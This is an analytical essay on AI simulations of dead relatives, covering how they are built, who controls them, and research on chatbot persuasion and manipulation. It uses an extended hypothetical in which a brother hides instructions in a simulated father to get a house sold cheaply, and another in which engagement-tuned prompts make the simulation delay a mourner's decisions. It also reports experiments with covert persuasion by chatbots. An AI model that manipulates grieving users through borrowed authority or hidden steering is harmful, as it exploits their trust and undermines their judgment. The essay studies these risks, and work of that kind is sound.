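# AI simulations of dead relatives and undue influence over the living

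## What a simulated relative is and how one is made

A simulated relative is an AI system that imitates a particular dead person for someone who knew them. The living person types or talks to it, and it replies in something like the dead person's manner, through text, a copy of their voice, or a moving picture of their face. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) lists more than a dozen names for these systems, including griefbot, deadbot, ghostbot and generative ghost, and reports no agreement on any of them.

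Mourners have long talked to their dead, at the graveside or in writing. Morris and Brubaker (2024) point out in *Generative Ghosts* that mourners imagine the replies in these conversations themselves. With a simulation, software writes them. People turn to simulations for comfort, and some also ask for advice. So it matters whether people give advice more weight when it seems to come from a dead mother or husband, and at what point that weight becomes manipulation or what courts call undue influence, which displaces a person's own free judgment.

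Some of the products on sale retrieve a dead person's own words, while others generate new ones. Two early chatbots differed in the same way. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda made one from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. According to Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), the bot at first only picked the most fitting sentence from a database of his real messages, but her team later enabled it to write new ones in his style. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Fredbot" of 2018 answers the family's questions only with exact quotations from the papers his father left behind.

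### How people build one

The cheapest method needs only a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from billions of words of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The user describes who the dead person was, how they talked and what they called the children, and can add some old messages as samples. The user then instructs the chatbot to reply as that person. The model processes all of this together with the user's latest message and produces a likely continuation. If a reply sounds wrong, the user can object, and the objection becomes part of the text that shapes the next reply.

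*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study at the University of Colorado in which each participant described a dead person's character and way of speaking in a short survey. The researchers made each simulation by putting this description into the instructions for GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They used the same model that other users get, without further training, although writers on the subject often describe such systems as "trained on" the dead person's data.

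Project December, a website that the game designer Jason Rohrer started in 2020, offers much the same procedure as a service. For the Scientific American article, its writer gave the site about a dozen of a dead father's emails and letters and a 100-word description of his personality and relationships. This was enough material for the site to simulate an argument about whether the father had been selfish.

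A simulation of this kind starts from the user's picture of the dead person, which omits whatever the user prefers to leave out. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports interviews with 26 users in China. One of them gave the chatbot her grandmother's warm memories, regrets and illnesses, but nothing that might shame the family.

A second method begins while the person is still alive. HereAfter AI, a subscription service, has an automated interviewer that asks people about their childhood, work and so on, and records the answers. After the death, relatives ask questions and the software finds the recording that fits. StoryFile does this with video. Re;memory, from DeepBrain AI, involves a seven-hour session of filming and interviews. The motive for such preparations can be simple. In CBS News' *AI simulations of loved ones help some mourners cope with grief*, Michael Bommer recalled that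 when he learned he was dying of colon cancer, his wife told him she would miss being able to ask him questions whenever she wanted.

Other services take material from the living person and generate new replies from it. You, Only Virtual, an American company, builds what it calls "Versonas" from messages, voice notes and long questionnaires. The magazine feature *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes one family of testers, the Gowins of Pennsylvania. The father, Jason, is a comedian who made his avatar after a cancer diagnosis and included his stand-up routines in the material. He is still alive, but his ten-year-old son Jayce already talks to "Robo-Dad" a few times a week and gets bedtime stories from it when his father is working late.

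A voice or a face can be added to either method. Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a person to produce a synthetic voice that can read any text aloud. Doug Adams, a Californian who also appears in the feature on the Gowins, cloned his mother's voice from more than 100 of her TikTok videos with help from the company ElevenLabs, and he finds it accurate, even the laugh. But results vary. In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) had a service copy one of their own voices, and the intended listener called it "too posh" and "the wrong accent".

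A copied voice makes a simulation sound like the dead person but gives it none of that person's knowledge. A perfect copy of a mother's voice can read out a script by her son, a language model or a thief equally well. In an Arizona court in 2025, an avatar of Chris Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage shooting, delivered a statement forgiving his killer. The face and voice were synthetic, and Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. She told Scientific American that they were not what she would have said herself, but what she knew her more forgiving brother would have said.

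### Which parts of an answer come from the dead person

In an invented case, a man writes that his mother Ruth taught the piano, called everyone "pet" and could not bear waste. When he asks the simulation whether he should sell her house, it might reply, "Sell it, pet, an empty house is a waste. I told your uncle the same about his boat."

The word "pet" comes from the description. The advice to sell, which is what the son wanted, is not in the data. It is an extrapolation from Ruth's hatred of waste, which makes it likely that a simulated Ruth would object to an empty house, though the real Ruth might well have made an exception for the one her children grew up in. The conversation about the boat is invented, the kind of detail that makes speech sound natural. The wording doesn't show which parts come from the description, which are extrapolated and which are invented.

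Morris and Brubaker reserve the term "generative ghost" for systems that can produce new content in character, such as an answer to a question about current events that the dead person never lived to see. No amount of data contains the person's answer to such a question, so even a well-made system has to extrapolate. More letters and longer interviews can only make the extrapolation better informed.

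The general model also contributes phrasing learned from other people's writing. The simulated father in Scientific American spoke of "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which sounded to the writer like thousands of news stories and not like a man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. A few messages later, the same process produced "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive", which did sound like him.

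In autumn 2024, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy spent about two days with each of four services, using their own lives as the data. HereAfter and a similar product, Almaya, only played back what the two researchers had recorded. Séance AI (which ran on GPT-4) and You, Only Virtual wrote new replies. The style of these replies closely followed the source material. Séance AI produced stiff, formal greetings when given emails, and short sentences, emojis and exclamation marks when given WhatsApp messages. You, Only Virtual kept repeating phrases from the character description that one of the researchers had typed in. Sometimes a system made up a memory. Models have improved since then and probably produce fewer clumsy repetitions, but it isn't clear that they produce fewer plausible inventions.

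The two researchers could spot a false memory because the memories were their own, but bereaved users often cannot. Jayce Gowin knew Robo-Dad was wrong when it gave his age as 14. But one of Li and Lan's interviewees read a message from her simulated grandmother about a scarf on a windy day and could not tell whether she had forgotten the day or the software had made it up.

Retrieval systems avoid most of this because every word is the dead person's, but the software still selects which words to play. If the person once said "go for it, life is short" about changing jobs, playing that recording in reply to a question about lending money to a cousin would be quite misleading, even though the recording is authentic.

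### The people involved

The data donor is the dead person whose messages, recordings or described traits the simulation draws on. The user is the living person who talks to it. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) adds a data recipient, the person who holds the donor's messages after the death and can give them to a service. The recipient is often also the user, but a daughter might instead have a simulation of her late father made for her mother to talk to.

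The provider is the company whose product or model runs the simulation, and a simulation can have two. The website Project December originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. After press reports about a man who used the site to talk to his dead fiancée, OpenAI reportedly cut off the site's access for breaking safety guidelines, and the site had to suspend operations until it had its own technology. Its users had no dealings with OpenAI, but their simulations had depended on it.

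The controller is whoever decides what the simulation says or what its goals are. This can be the provider, the user, the donor, or a fraudster with a cloned voice. Stacey Wales had complete control of her brother's avatar. In the Gowin household, the donor himself shares control. When Jayce once asked Robo-Dad whether it was his real dad, it answered yes, and his parents told the system that it could not claim that. The conversation feels like it is between two people, as Worth's *Generative ghosts have landlords* puts it, but the company that hosts the simulation is always a third party.

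### First person, third person and the other design choices

Jayce's question touched on the design choice that researchers have studied most directly, which is whether a simulation speaks as the dead person or about them. Morris and Brubaker call the first type reincarnation. It speaks in the first person, saying things like "I miss you" or "I love tulips". They call the second type representation. It speaks in the third person, as a family archivist might, saying things like "Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip." The distinction also depends on tense, on the system's name (calling it Fredbot distinguishes it from Fred), and on any rules about whether it may claim to be alive or to have a soul.

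A builder may need to change only a line or two of the instructions to switch a simulation from one form to the other. In the Colorado study, many users addressed even the third-person version as "grandma" or "grandpa".

Morris and Brubaker count this choice as one of seven dimensions along which simulations differ.

| Dimension | The choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The donor makes it, or somebody else does | A man records his life story for his grandchildren; a man builds his fiancée from her old messages years after her death |
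| Deployment timeline | It starts before the death or after it | Robo-Dad is in use while Jason Gowin is alive |
| Anthropomorphism | It speaks as the dead person or about them | "I love tulips"; "she loved tulips" |
| Multiplicity | There is one version or there are several | The widow's version discusses her husband's religious beliefs; the version for his colleagues does not |
| Cutoff date | It stays as it was or goes on changing | A simulated child remains small for ever, or ages year by year |
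| Embodiment | It is purely virtual or has some kind of body | A text chatbot; the virtual-reality figure of her young daughter that a South Korean mother, Jang Ji-sun, met on film |
| Representee | It imitates a human or a non-human | A grandmother; the family dog |

Of these choices, they expect first-person speech, a character that keeps evolving, and a physical body to raise the risk that a mourner takes the simulation for the actual person. This is a reasoned guess from a design perspective, and they did not test it in an experiment.

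### Who offers simulations and who uses them

Specialised services are easy to find in 2026 and can be cheap. Super Brain, a Chinese company, says it can digitally revive a person from 30 seconds of audio or video, with prices starting at 20 yuan (about $3), while Eternos charges roughly $5,000 for an AI twin, according to Worth. In *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, Spitale and Germani (2025) found a similar range, from a few dollars for a text chat session to thousands for a custom video avatar. Microsoft and Meta hold patents on simulating the dead, though Meta has said it has no plans to pursue the idea.

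The number of users is much harder to establish, because nearly every figure comes from a company selling a product. The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* quotes a report in Nature that more than half a dozen platforms offer ready-made simulations and that developers speak of millions of users. Companies that specialize in these simulations give much lower numbers. Around the end of 2024, TribLive reported about 1,000 users for You, Only Virtual, 3,664 people who had tried Project December, and a few thousand customers in China for Super Brain. By mid-2026, Justin Harrison, the founder of You, Only Virtual, still put its users in the thousands. He has no reason to understate the figure, so it is more believable than the millions, at least for products designed to simulate the dead.

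Many people simulate a dead relative without such a product. Of Li and Lan's 26 interviewees, 20 had used a general chatbot, and 17 of those had used Doubao, the assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. Li and Lan found their interviewees on social media, so the proportions are weak evidence about China as a whole. But reports from the United States show a similar pattern. Scientific American found people who had used ChatGPT or Gemini for this, and others who had used the companion apps Replika and Character.ai. The feature on the Gowins describes a laboratory technician named Anthony, who spent $30 on the companion platform Botify to recreate a cousin who had died a month earlier. Almost two years later, he still chats with the simulation, including about dating.

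Some of the millions of users that developers cite, if they exist, may be people who use general chatbots this way. Nobody has published a count, and one would be hard to make because providers can't easily separate conversations with simulated relatives from other role-play. There is also little sign that most people want such a chatbot. *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age.’* (Beauchemin, 2026) reported in July on a Canadian survey in which a majority said they would not turn to one after losing a partner.

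## How persuasion, manipulation and undue influence differ

Suppose Helen has inherited her father's house. Her brother Martin wants to buy it for $300,000, though it would probably fetch $400,000 on the open market. Since the funeral, Helen has spent many evenings talking to a simulation of their father, which Martin set up for her on a general chatbot. Martin's instructions to the chatbot, which Helen has never seen, include the line "Dad wanted the house to stay in the family and would be glad for Martin to have it." When she asks whether she should sell to Martin, the simulation replies, "Let him have it, love. I never wanted strangers in that kitchen," and she sells him the house.

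Most people would object to what Martin did, but it is harder to say exactly what was wrong, because persuasion, manipulation and undue influence overlap, and only undue influence is a legal category.

### A case of each

Persuasion, in the narrow sense that philosophers use, means giving people reasons they can weigh. Martin would be persuading Helen if he argued in person that the roof needs replacing, that he can pay cash and that she would save the agent's fee. She knows he has an interest in the outcome, and she can get her own quote for the roof. If she then accepts $300,000, she may have made a poor bargain, but nobody has manipulated her and a court would have little reason to interfere.

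Manipulation works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons they can weigh. The philosopher Joel Rudinow gave much the same definition in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Much manipulation never reaches a court. If Helen types goodnight to a simulation of her dead relative, reads "Don't go yet, it's so quiet here" and stays up until two, the message exploits her guilt, but there is no transaction for a court to undo.

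Undue influence is the legal ground for undoing a gift, contract or will when another's influence displaced the person's own free judgment. It doesn't always require manipulation. Imagine Helen's father is still alive and asks her to sell him her flat cheaply. He honestly believes the sale would be good for her, explains why, and urges her to think it over. She signs without reading because she has never refused him anything. He hasn't deceived her or set out to use her obedience, but a court might still undo the sale because she hardly exercised her own judgment.

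### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers agree more about examples of manipulation than about its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that someone might use when reasons have failed to persuade another person. A simulated parent could use several of them, such as making a son or daughter feel guilty about what they prefer, or making them doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the parent's.

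On one influential view, these tactics all involve concealment. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Martin's line in the instructions fits this definition well, because Helen can't see it and the sentence about the kitchen sounds like her father.

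Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. A guilt trip is the standard example. If Helen reads "It would break my heart if you sold to strangers", she can see the source and purpose of the pressure. Klenk also notes an odd consequence of requiring manipulation to be hidden. Helen could make the manipulation disappear by finding the instructions, although Martin would have done exactly the same thing. This requirement also invites people to blame her for not looking, and it makes teaching users to be more alert seem like a complete remedy.

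Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. For instance, a belief should be true, and guilt should be in proportion to the wrong. This account covers Martin's line if he made up their father's wish. But if the father really did want him to have the house, Helen's belief about the wish is true, and she is still being tricked, because she takes the reply as evidence independent of Martin. If he had told her the same thing himself, she would have allowed for his self-interest.

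Trickery doesn't explain nagging or emotional blackmail, which work by making refusal unpleasant. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure that stops short of coercion as manipulation. Noggle's 2025 theory tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, or akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgment. On this theory, Helen's mistake is akrasia if she knows the price is bad and sells anyway to stop the reproaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether pressure does work through akrasia.

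Klenk's own definition looks at the influencer's attitude. In slightly simplified form, M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if:

- M uses some method to get S to do, think or feel something, and
- M does not care whether that method shows S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Under this definition, Martin manipulated Helen even if he sincerely thought the sale was best for her. He may have cared whether she had good reasons to sell, but he chose their father's voice because it would work, and he would have chosen it even if it showed her none of those reasons. The definition also covers a lot of ordinary salesmanship and much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because he does not assume that manipulation is always wrong.

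Scholars also dispute how much manipulation damages a person's capacity to decide. Susser and colleagues argue that online manipulation harms autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be the target of manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show it with evidence. Showing manipulation likewise isn't enough to show undue influence. Martin's hidden line may be enough to show that he manipulated Helen, but to show that her judgment gave way, one would have to know how she reached the decision, including whether she asked anyone else or had already been thinking of selling to him.

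### A letter, and a simulation she made herself

Two changes to the story help to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of having had a father.

In one version there is no simulation, only a handwritten letter in which the father says he would like Martin to have the house. The letter may move Helen as strongly as any chatbot could, and she may be grieving just as much when she reads it. But the wish is really his, and she can check the handwriting or ask the lawyer who kept the letter. If letters like this turned out to move people as much as simulations do, the influence would come from the wishes of the dead, and the software would add nothing to it. Unlike a simulation, though, a letter can't answer questions. If Helen wants to know whether her father would have said the same at $100,000 below the market price, she has to work that out herself. A simulation will produce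 an answer in his style, on a point he may never have considered.

In the other version Helen wrote the instructions herself. She mentioned that her father fussed over the garden and that he was always bailing Martin out. When the reply favors Martin, it extrapolates from her description, and Martin had no part in it. This is hard to call manipulation, since nobody has deceived her or is using her. She may even find it useful, as people do when they argue with themselves aloud. The risk is that she mistakes her own guess about her father for his opinion and gives it more weight than she otherwise would.

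### When nobody intends it

Suppose instead that Martin is not involved, and the company running the simulation earns more the longer Helen talks. Its staff try many versions of the instructions and keep whichever produce the longest conversations. They have no view about the house. But settling a question tends to end a conversation, so the version they keep might produce replies like "Let's sleep on it, love. Come and talk to me tomorrow." Nobody at the company wrote that reply or thought about its effect on Helen, who needs to make a decision.

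The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses an algorithm that selects features of a website in just this way, and sets out several answers to whether it manipulates people. One is that manipulation requires no intention. Another is that it does require intention, so the algorithm manipulates nobody. A compromise is that machines manipulate in a looser sense of the word. A fourth is to look for carelessness, either in how the system exerts its influence or in designers who took too little care to keep it from using manipulative methods.

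Even between people, manipulation can involve little conscious intention. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who sends extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but it seems natural to call her behavior manipulative. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, thinks it is enough intent for manipulation if someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how they do it.

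Carelessness is probably the most useful test for simulated relatives, because it identifies someone who could have acted differently. The company aims for more conversation, and its staff could have checked what sort of replies they were selecting for. The test sensibly excludes cases where nobody aimed for the result. For example, Helen might build a simulation on a general chatbot, and the model might advise her to sell to Martin merely because families in its training text tend to stick together. That would be bad advice from a trusted-sounding source rather than manipulation, though it could cost her just as much money.

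### How strongly ordinary chatbots persuade

Chatbots can already change people's minds without imitating anyone, so the question is whether imitating a dead relative makes them more persuasive. The best baseline comes from experiments on political opinions and charitable giving, none of which involved a simulated relative.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Relative to that group, persuaders recruited at random from the public moved opinion by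 4.7 points, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3. AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation 6.6 pence above the comparison group's, and the AI raised it 21.3 pence above.

Hackenburg and colleagues favor quantity of information as the explanation. The AI wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for debaters, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing which persuaders were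 telling them falsehoods.

This advantage would mostly disappear in a convincing simulation of Helen's father. "Let him have it, love" contains no checkable claims, and a father who suddenly wrote 300 words on local house prices would no longer sound like himself. So if brief remarks from a simulated relative do turn out to be unusually persuasive, something other than the volume of facts must explain it. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that, because their persuaders were strangers to their audience, AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

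The effects also faded. Among participants in the opinion experiments who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. When participants in the charity experiment made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect. This is somewhat reassuring about opinions, but less so for Helen, because the persuasion would need to last only until she signs.

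In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the AI models they tested outperformed standard campaign advertisements across two survey experiments with 19,145 participants.

Researchers arranged all of these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot during that time and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued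 against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, though the three-question scale showed a slight effect. One reason is that the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it. But even those who encountered it shifted much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

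Hidden instructions could still pose a real risk to Helen despite this result. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention its subject, whereas Helen raises the sale of the house herself and wants an answer. Martin conceals his own part in that answer. A smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform is closer to her situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favorably to some participants and gave others a balanced view. The hidden slant moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a concealed slant can work reasonably well once the conversation is on the right subject.

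Knowing that they are dealing with an AI, or that it is trying to convince them, doesn't seem to help people much either. Participants in the open conversation about basic income clearly noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but their views still shifted. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were just as persuasive with an AI label as without one, though most participants believed the label. Helen already knows that she is talking to an AI. She needs to be told that Martin wrote the instructions, and these experiments didn't test that kind of disclosure.

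### The argument for unusual leverage

Leverage here means the extra change in a belief or choice that comes from attributing a message to the dead relative. Researchers could measure it by giving two similar groups the same advice in the same words, with one group hearing it from an ordinary assistant and the other from a simulated parent. If the assistant moved people by 10 points and the simulated parent by 16, the leverage would be 6 points. Leverage could also be negative. Because Helen knew her father for decades, she might reject advice from a clumsy imitation of him that she would have accepted from a neutral chatbot.

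The case for expecting leverage to be large, and for worrying about who uses it, rests on four premises:

1. The simulation borrows the dead person's standing, so that users give its words some of the trust or obedience they gave the relative.
2. Grief lowers resistance to influence.
3. The user cannot check what the simulation says about the dead person.
4. The controller may have interests other than the user's.

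Borrowed standing is the argument's central premise because it is the only one directly about the effect of the name on the message. Grief and the difficulty of checking could increase that effect, but a grieving person is just as bereaved when talking to an ordinary chatbot. The controller's interests determine whether someone is likely to use the leverage against the user, but they don't add to it. Without those interests, Helen could still be badly misled, but only by accident.

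The two-group experiment would directly test borrowed standing. If people followed the advice equally often whichever name was on it, the premise would be false, at least for that kind of decision. Users' reports that a simulation "felt like Dad" would not show whether the premise is true, because someone can be moved to tears by a simulation and still ignore its view on house prices.

The premise about grief is harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign people to lose a parent. They can compare recently bereaved people with similar people who are not bereaved, or follow the same people as their grief eases, and measure how far they shift in response to the same advice. The premise would fail if the bereaved shifted no further than the others. They may well shift less, for instance because grief makes some people put off decisions.

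Users can sometimes check what a simulation tells them, so the premise that they can't is too strong if it means never. Jayce Gowin caught his father's avatar getting his age wrong, and Helen could ask an aunt whether her father had ever talked about strangers in the kitchen. The premise depends on whether users detect inventions reliably enough to protect themselves. To test this, researchers could mix true statements about the relative, taken from letters or recordings, with plausible false ones and ask users to sort them. If users did this well, or if in ordinary use they regularly checked with family before acting, the premise would be much weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues found that users of ordinary chatbots are also poor at spotting false claims, but those users can look up a fact about roofing costs, while Helen has no published record of what her father would have wanted.

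The premise is only that controllers' interests may differ from the user's, so one honest controller, such as a brother, doesn't refute it. Refuting it would take evidence that such conflicts are rare or that something reliably prevents controllers from acting on them. Many users write their own instructions for a general chatbot, and most of these cases involve no scheming relative. But the company that runs the chatbot still decides how the model behaves and how to make money from the conversation.

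## Why words attributed to a dead relative carry weight

Helen could have had several reasons to listen when the simulation told her to let Martin have the house. Perhaps her father had usually been right about money, or she felt she owed it to him, or she wanted him to be pleased with her. The argument's first premise, borrowed standing, covers all of these motives, but they respond to different things. A valuer's report might outweigh her trust in his judgment, but it would not change her sense of duty.

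### Where the authority of the dead comes from

Words attributed to a dead relative carry weight partly because the relative earned trust in life. In *The Experiences of Grief and Personal Growth in University Students*, bereaved students said they were grateful for the dead person's sound advice and had adopted some of that person's values. When something was hard, Mark, aged 25, drew on the example of his grandmother, who had struggled and managed. This kind of influence occurs without an AI simulation. Bereavement psychologists call a lasting inner relationship with the dead a "continuing bond", and it can be part of normal grief. According to *Still With Me*, which tests a questionnaire on such bonds in Germany, one form is the influence of the dead person's character and beliefs on everyday life.

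A good record is a reason to trust Helen's father, but the simulation's advice comes from a language model extrapolating from a few lines about him. His record also covers only the subjects he understood. On other subjects, Helen may trust a chatbot speaking under its own name more than she ever trusted him. After a week of asking chatbots for advice, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) were more comfortable asking a chatbot than an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. If Helen's father was hopeless with taxes, putting his name on tax advice could make her less likely to follow it.

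A duty to the dead doesn't depend on whether they were right. If Helen sells the house to Martin because "it's what Dad wanted", she is obeying her father's wish rather than treating it as evidence about the price, so telling her that the house is worth $400,000 doesn't address her reason for selling. Jane Lyon, a widow who sued a spirit medium in London in the 1860s, testified that she had obeyed what she took to be her husband's spirit.

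Promises make the duty more specific. Suppose Helen promised her father in the hospital that she would look after Martin. The simulation then only has to interpret an obligation she already has: "You said you'd look after him, love. This is how." Normally the person who received a promise can explain what they meant by it or let the other person off. Helen's father can no longer do this, but a simulation of him will readily produce words that seem to.

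People also want approval and forgiveness from the dead. Live Science's *AI griefbots could change how we mourn* describes how a woman called Roro made a chatbot of her mother and released a public version. A friend then wrote to her that her mother would be so proud, and Roro broke down in tears and called it "incredibly healing". In *The bereavement experiences of families of potential organ donors*, one family was glad that two relatives had reconciled before one of them died suddenly. A man called Steve kept regretting missed opportunities with his relative Pierre, though he knew he had done what he could.

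A simulation could offer someone like Steve forgiveness in Pierre's manner, which may do him good. The therapist Robert Neimeyer told Scientific American that he sometimes asks a troubled patient to imagine the dead person sitting beside them, healed of the pain they carried in life and ready to talk. But whoever controls a simulation can make its approval conditional, for example by having it say, "I'd be so proud of you if you and Martin settled this."

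Finally, the dead can't disown what a simulation attributes to them. If Martin misquoted a living father, the father could phone Helen and deny it. The Gowins could correct Robo-Dad partly because the man it imitates was in the room. After a death, an aunt can say "that doesn't sound like him", but Helen then has to choose between the aunt's impression and the simulation's. Her father's inability to object doesn't give her a reason to trust the simulation, but it does allow a false attribution to last, and the other motives can then add to its influence.

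### What sixteen people did with a simulated relative

The most detailed evidence on how people treat such a simulation comes from Manning and colleagues at the University of Colorado. They recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost someone close and were willing to talk to an AI based on that person. Ten chose a grandparent, three a parent or stepparent, and none a spouse. The time since the death ranged from less than a year to more than 20 years.

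Each participant joined a video call of about an hour and chatted by text with two simulations of the same person, for about 20 minutes each. One simulation spoke in the first person, and the other, introduced as a narrator, spoke in the third. The researchers randomized the order and interviewed everyone afterwards.

Participants met a human operator at the start of the call, before the camera went off. The operator copied each participant's message into ChatGPT, checked GPT-4's answer, edited it lightly if necessary and pasted it into the chat. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. The checking kept harmful messages out, but it also made the simulation slower and more carefully supervised than the ones people use at home.

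Many participants felt closer to the first-person version. One woman said it was giving her "the closure I needed so bad." CU Boulder's own article about the research, *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, says that participants preferred this version across the board. But the paper itself describes a woman who had lost her mother and preferred the third-person version because the other was "almost too real".

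A man of 30 whose grandfather had died three years earlier came closest to showing how a simulation's words can take on a dead relative's authority. He typed, "Grandpa, I don't know if I'm on the right path," and asked what his grandfather would tell him. The third-person version of the simulation replied by describing what his grandfather would have said. "That sounds like him," the man answered, adding that his grandfather hadn't always said much, "but when he did, it stuck." GPT-4 had produced a guess from a short description, and the man connected it with the few remarks of his grandfather's that had stayed with him. Nobody recorded whether he did anything about his path afterwards.

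The grandmother of one 50-year-old woman had promised, when the woman was a child, to visit her after death. "Thank you for following through on your promise to visit me," the woman wrote to the first-person version of the simulation, and she asked it to come again. Her grandmother's promise put no obligation on her, but she credited the simulation with keeping it, and a person who feels that grateful may find it harder to refuse a request.

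Participants cared more about whether a reply's words, warmth and rhythm felt right than about whether it was factually accurate. One was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the bot had come up with it, though it would suit almost anybody. Another found the third-person version more like her grandmother than the first-person one, because her grandmother had never really conversed and "just talked at you".

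So users test a simulation by its manner, which is what language models imitate best. Helen would notice at once if her father's simulation called her "sweetheart" instead of "love". The same test wouldn't reveal Martin's hidden instruction about the house, because the instruction changes the simulation's advice but not how it speaks.

Participants often treated the third-person narrator as the relative it described. In several sessions, they began to call it "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself. Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. The man who asked about his path was uncomfortable with a stranger claiming to represent his grandfather, but he confided in it anyway. This is a problem for proposals to use third-person speech as a safeguard.

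In these sessions, some people asked a simulated relative for guidance and accepted the answer as in character. We don't know whether the answer changed what anyone believed or did, because the researchers didn't measure this before and after. The sixteen volunteers had all agreed to try the technology, so we can learn little from them about people who would find it absurd or offensive. We also can't tell from a single session whether the effect grows or wears off.

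Above all, nobody in the study talked to an ordinary chatbot for comparison. The man might have told plain ChatGPT about his path and taken its answer just as seriously. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), British participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group that had chatted with it about hobbies.

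### "I know it is not real"

All 16 participants knew they were dealing with software, as nearly all users do. Some users dismiss what a chatbot says for that reason, but others are still influenced by it. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) describes a trial of mental-health chatbots that imitated the user's own way of talking. One participant said a bot "does not actually care and is just programmed to respond", but many others were more receptive to the advice because it resembled what they would have done themselves. One of them called it "that extra push I need to make decisions".

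The example of fiction only partly answers the objection. People cry over characters they know are invented, a puzzle philosophers call the paradox of fiction, so knowing that something is unreal doesn't prevent real emotion. But a cinema audience that fears for a character stays in its seats, so the emotion need not lead to action.

Experiments on deepfakes, which are synthetic videos of people saying things they never said, have examined judgment as well as emotion. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video in which a local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some participants first saw a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. They still rated the official's guilt at 0.87 on average, on a scale from –3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A control group,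 which saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, averaged –0.40.

Even among the 52 people in the first experiment who believed the video was fake, 28 relied on what the official said in it to conclude that he was guilty. In two further experiments, one of them about a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat, the figures were 21 of 47 and 15 of 30. The warnings did help. In the second experiment, 86% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the man guilty because of it, compared with 47% of those who saw the specific warning.

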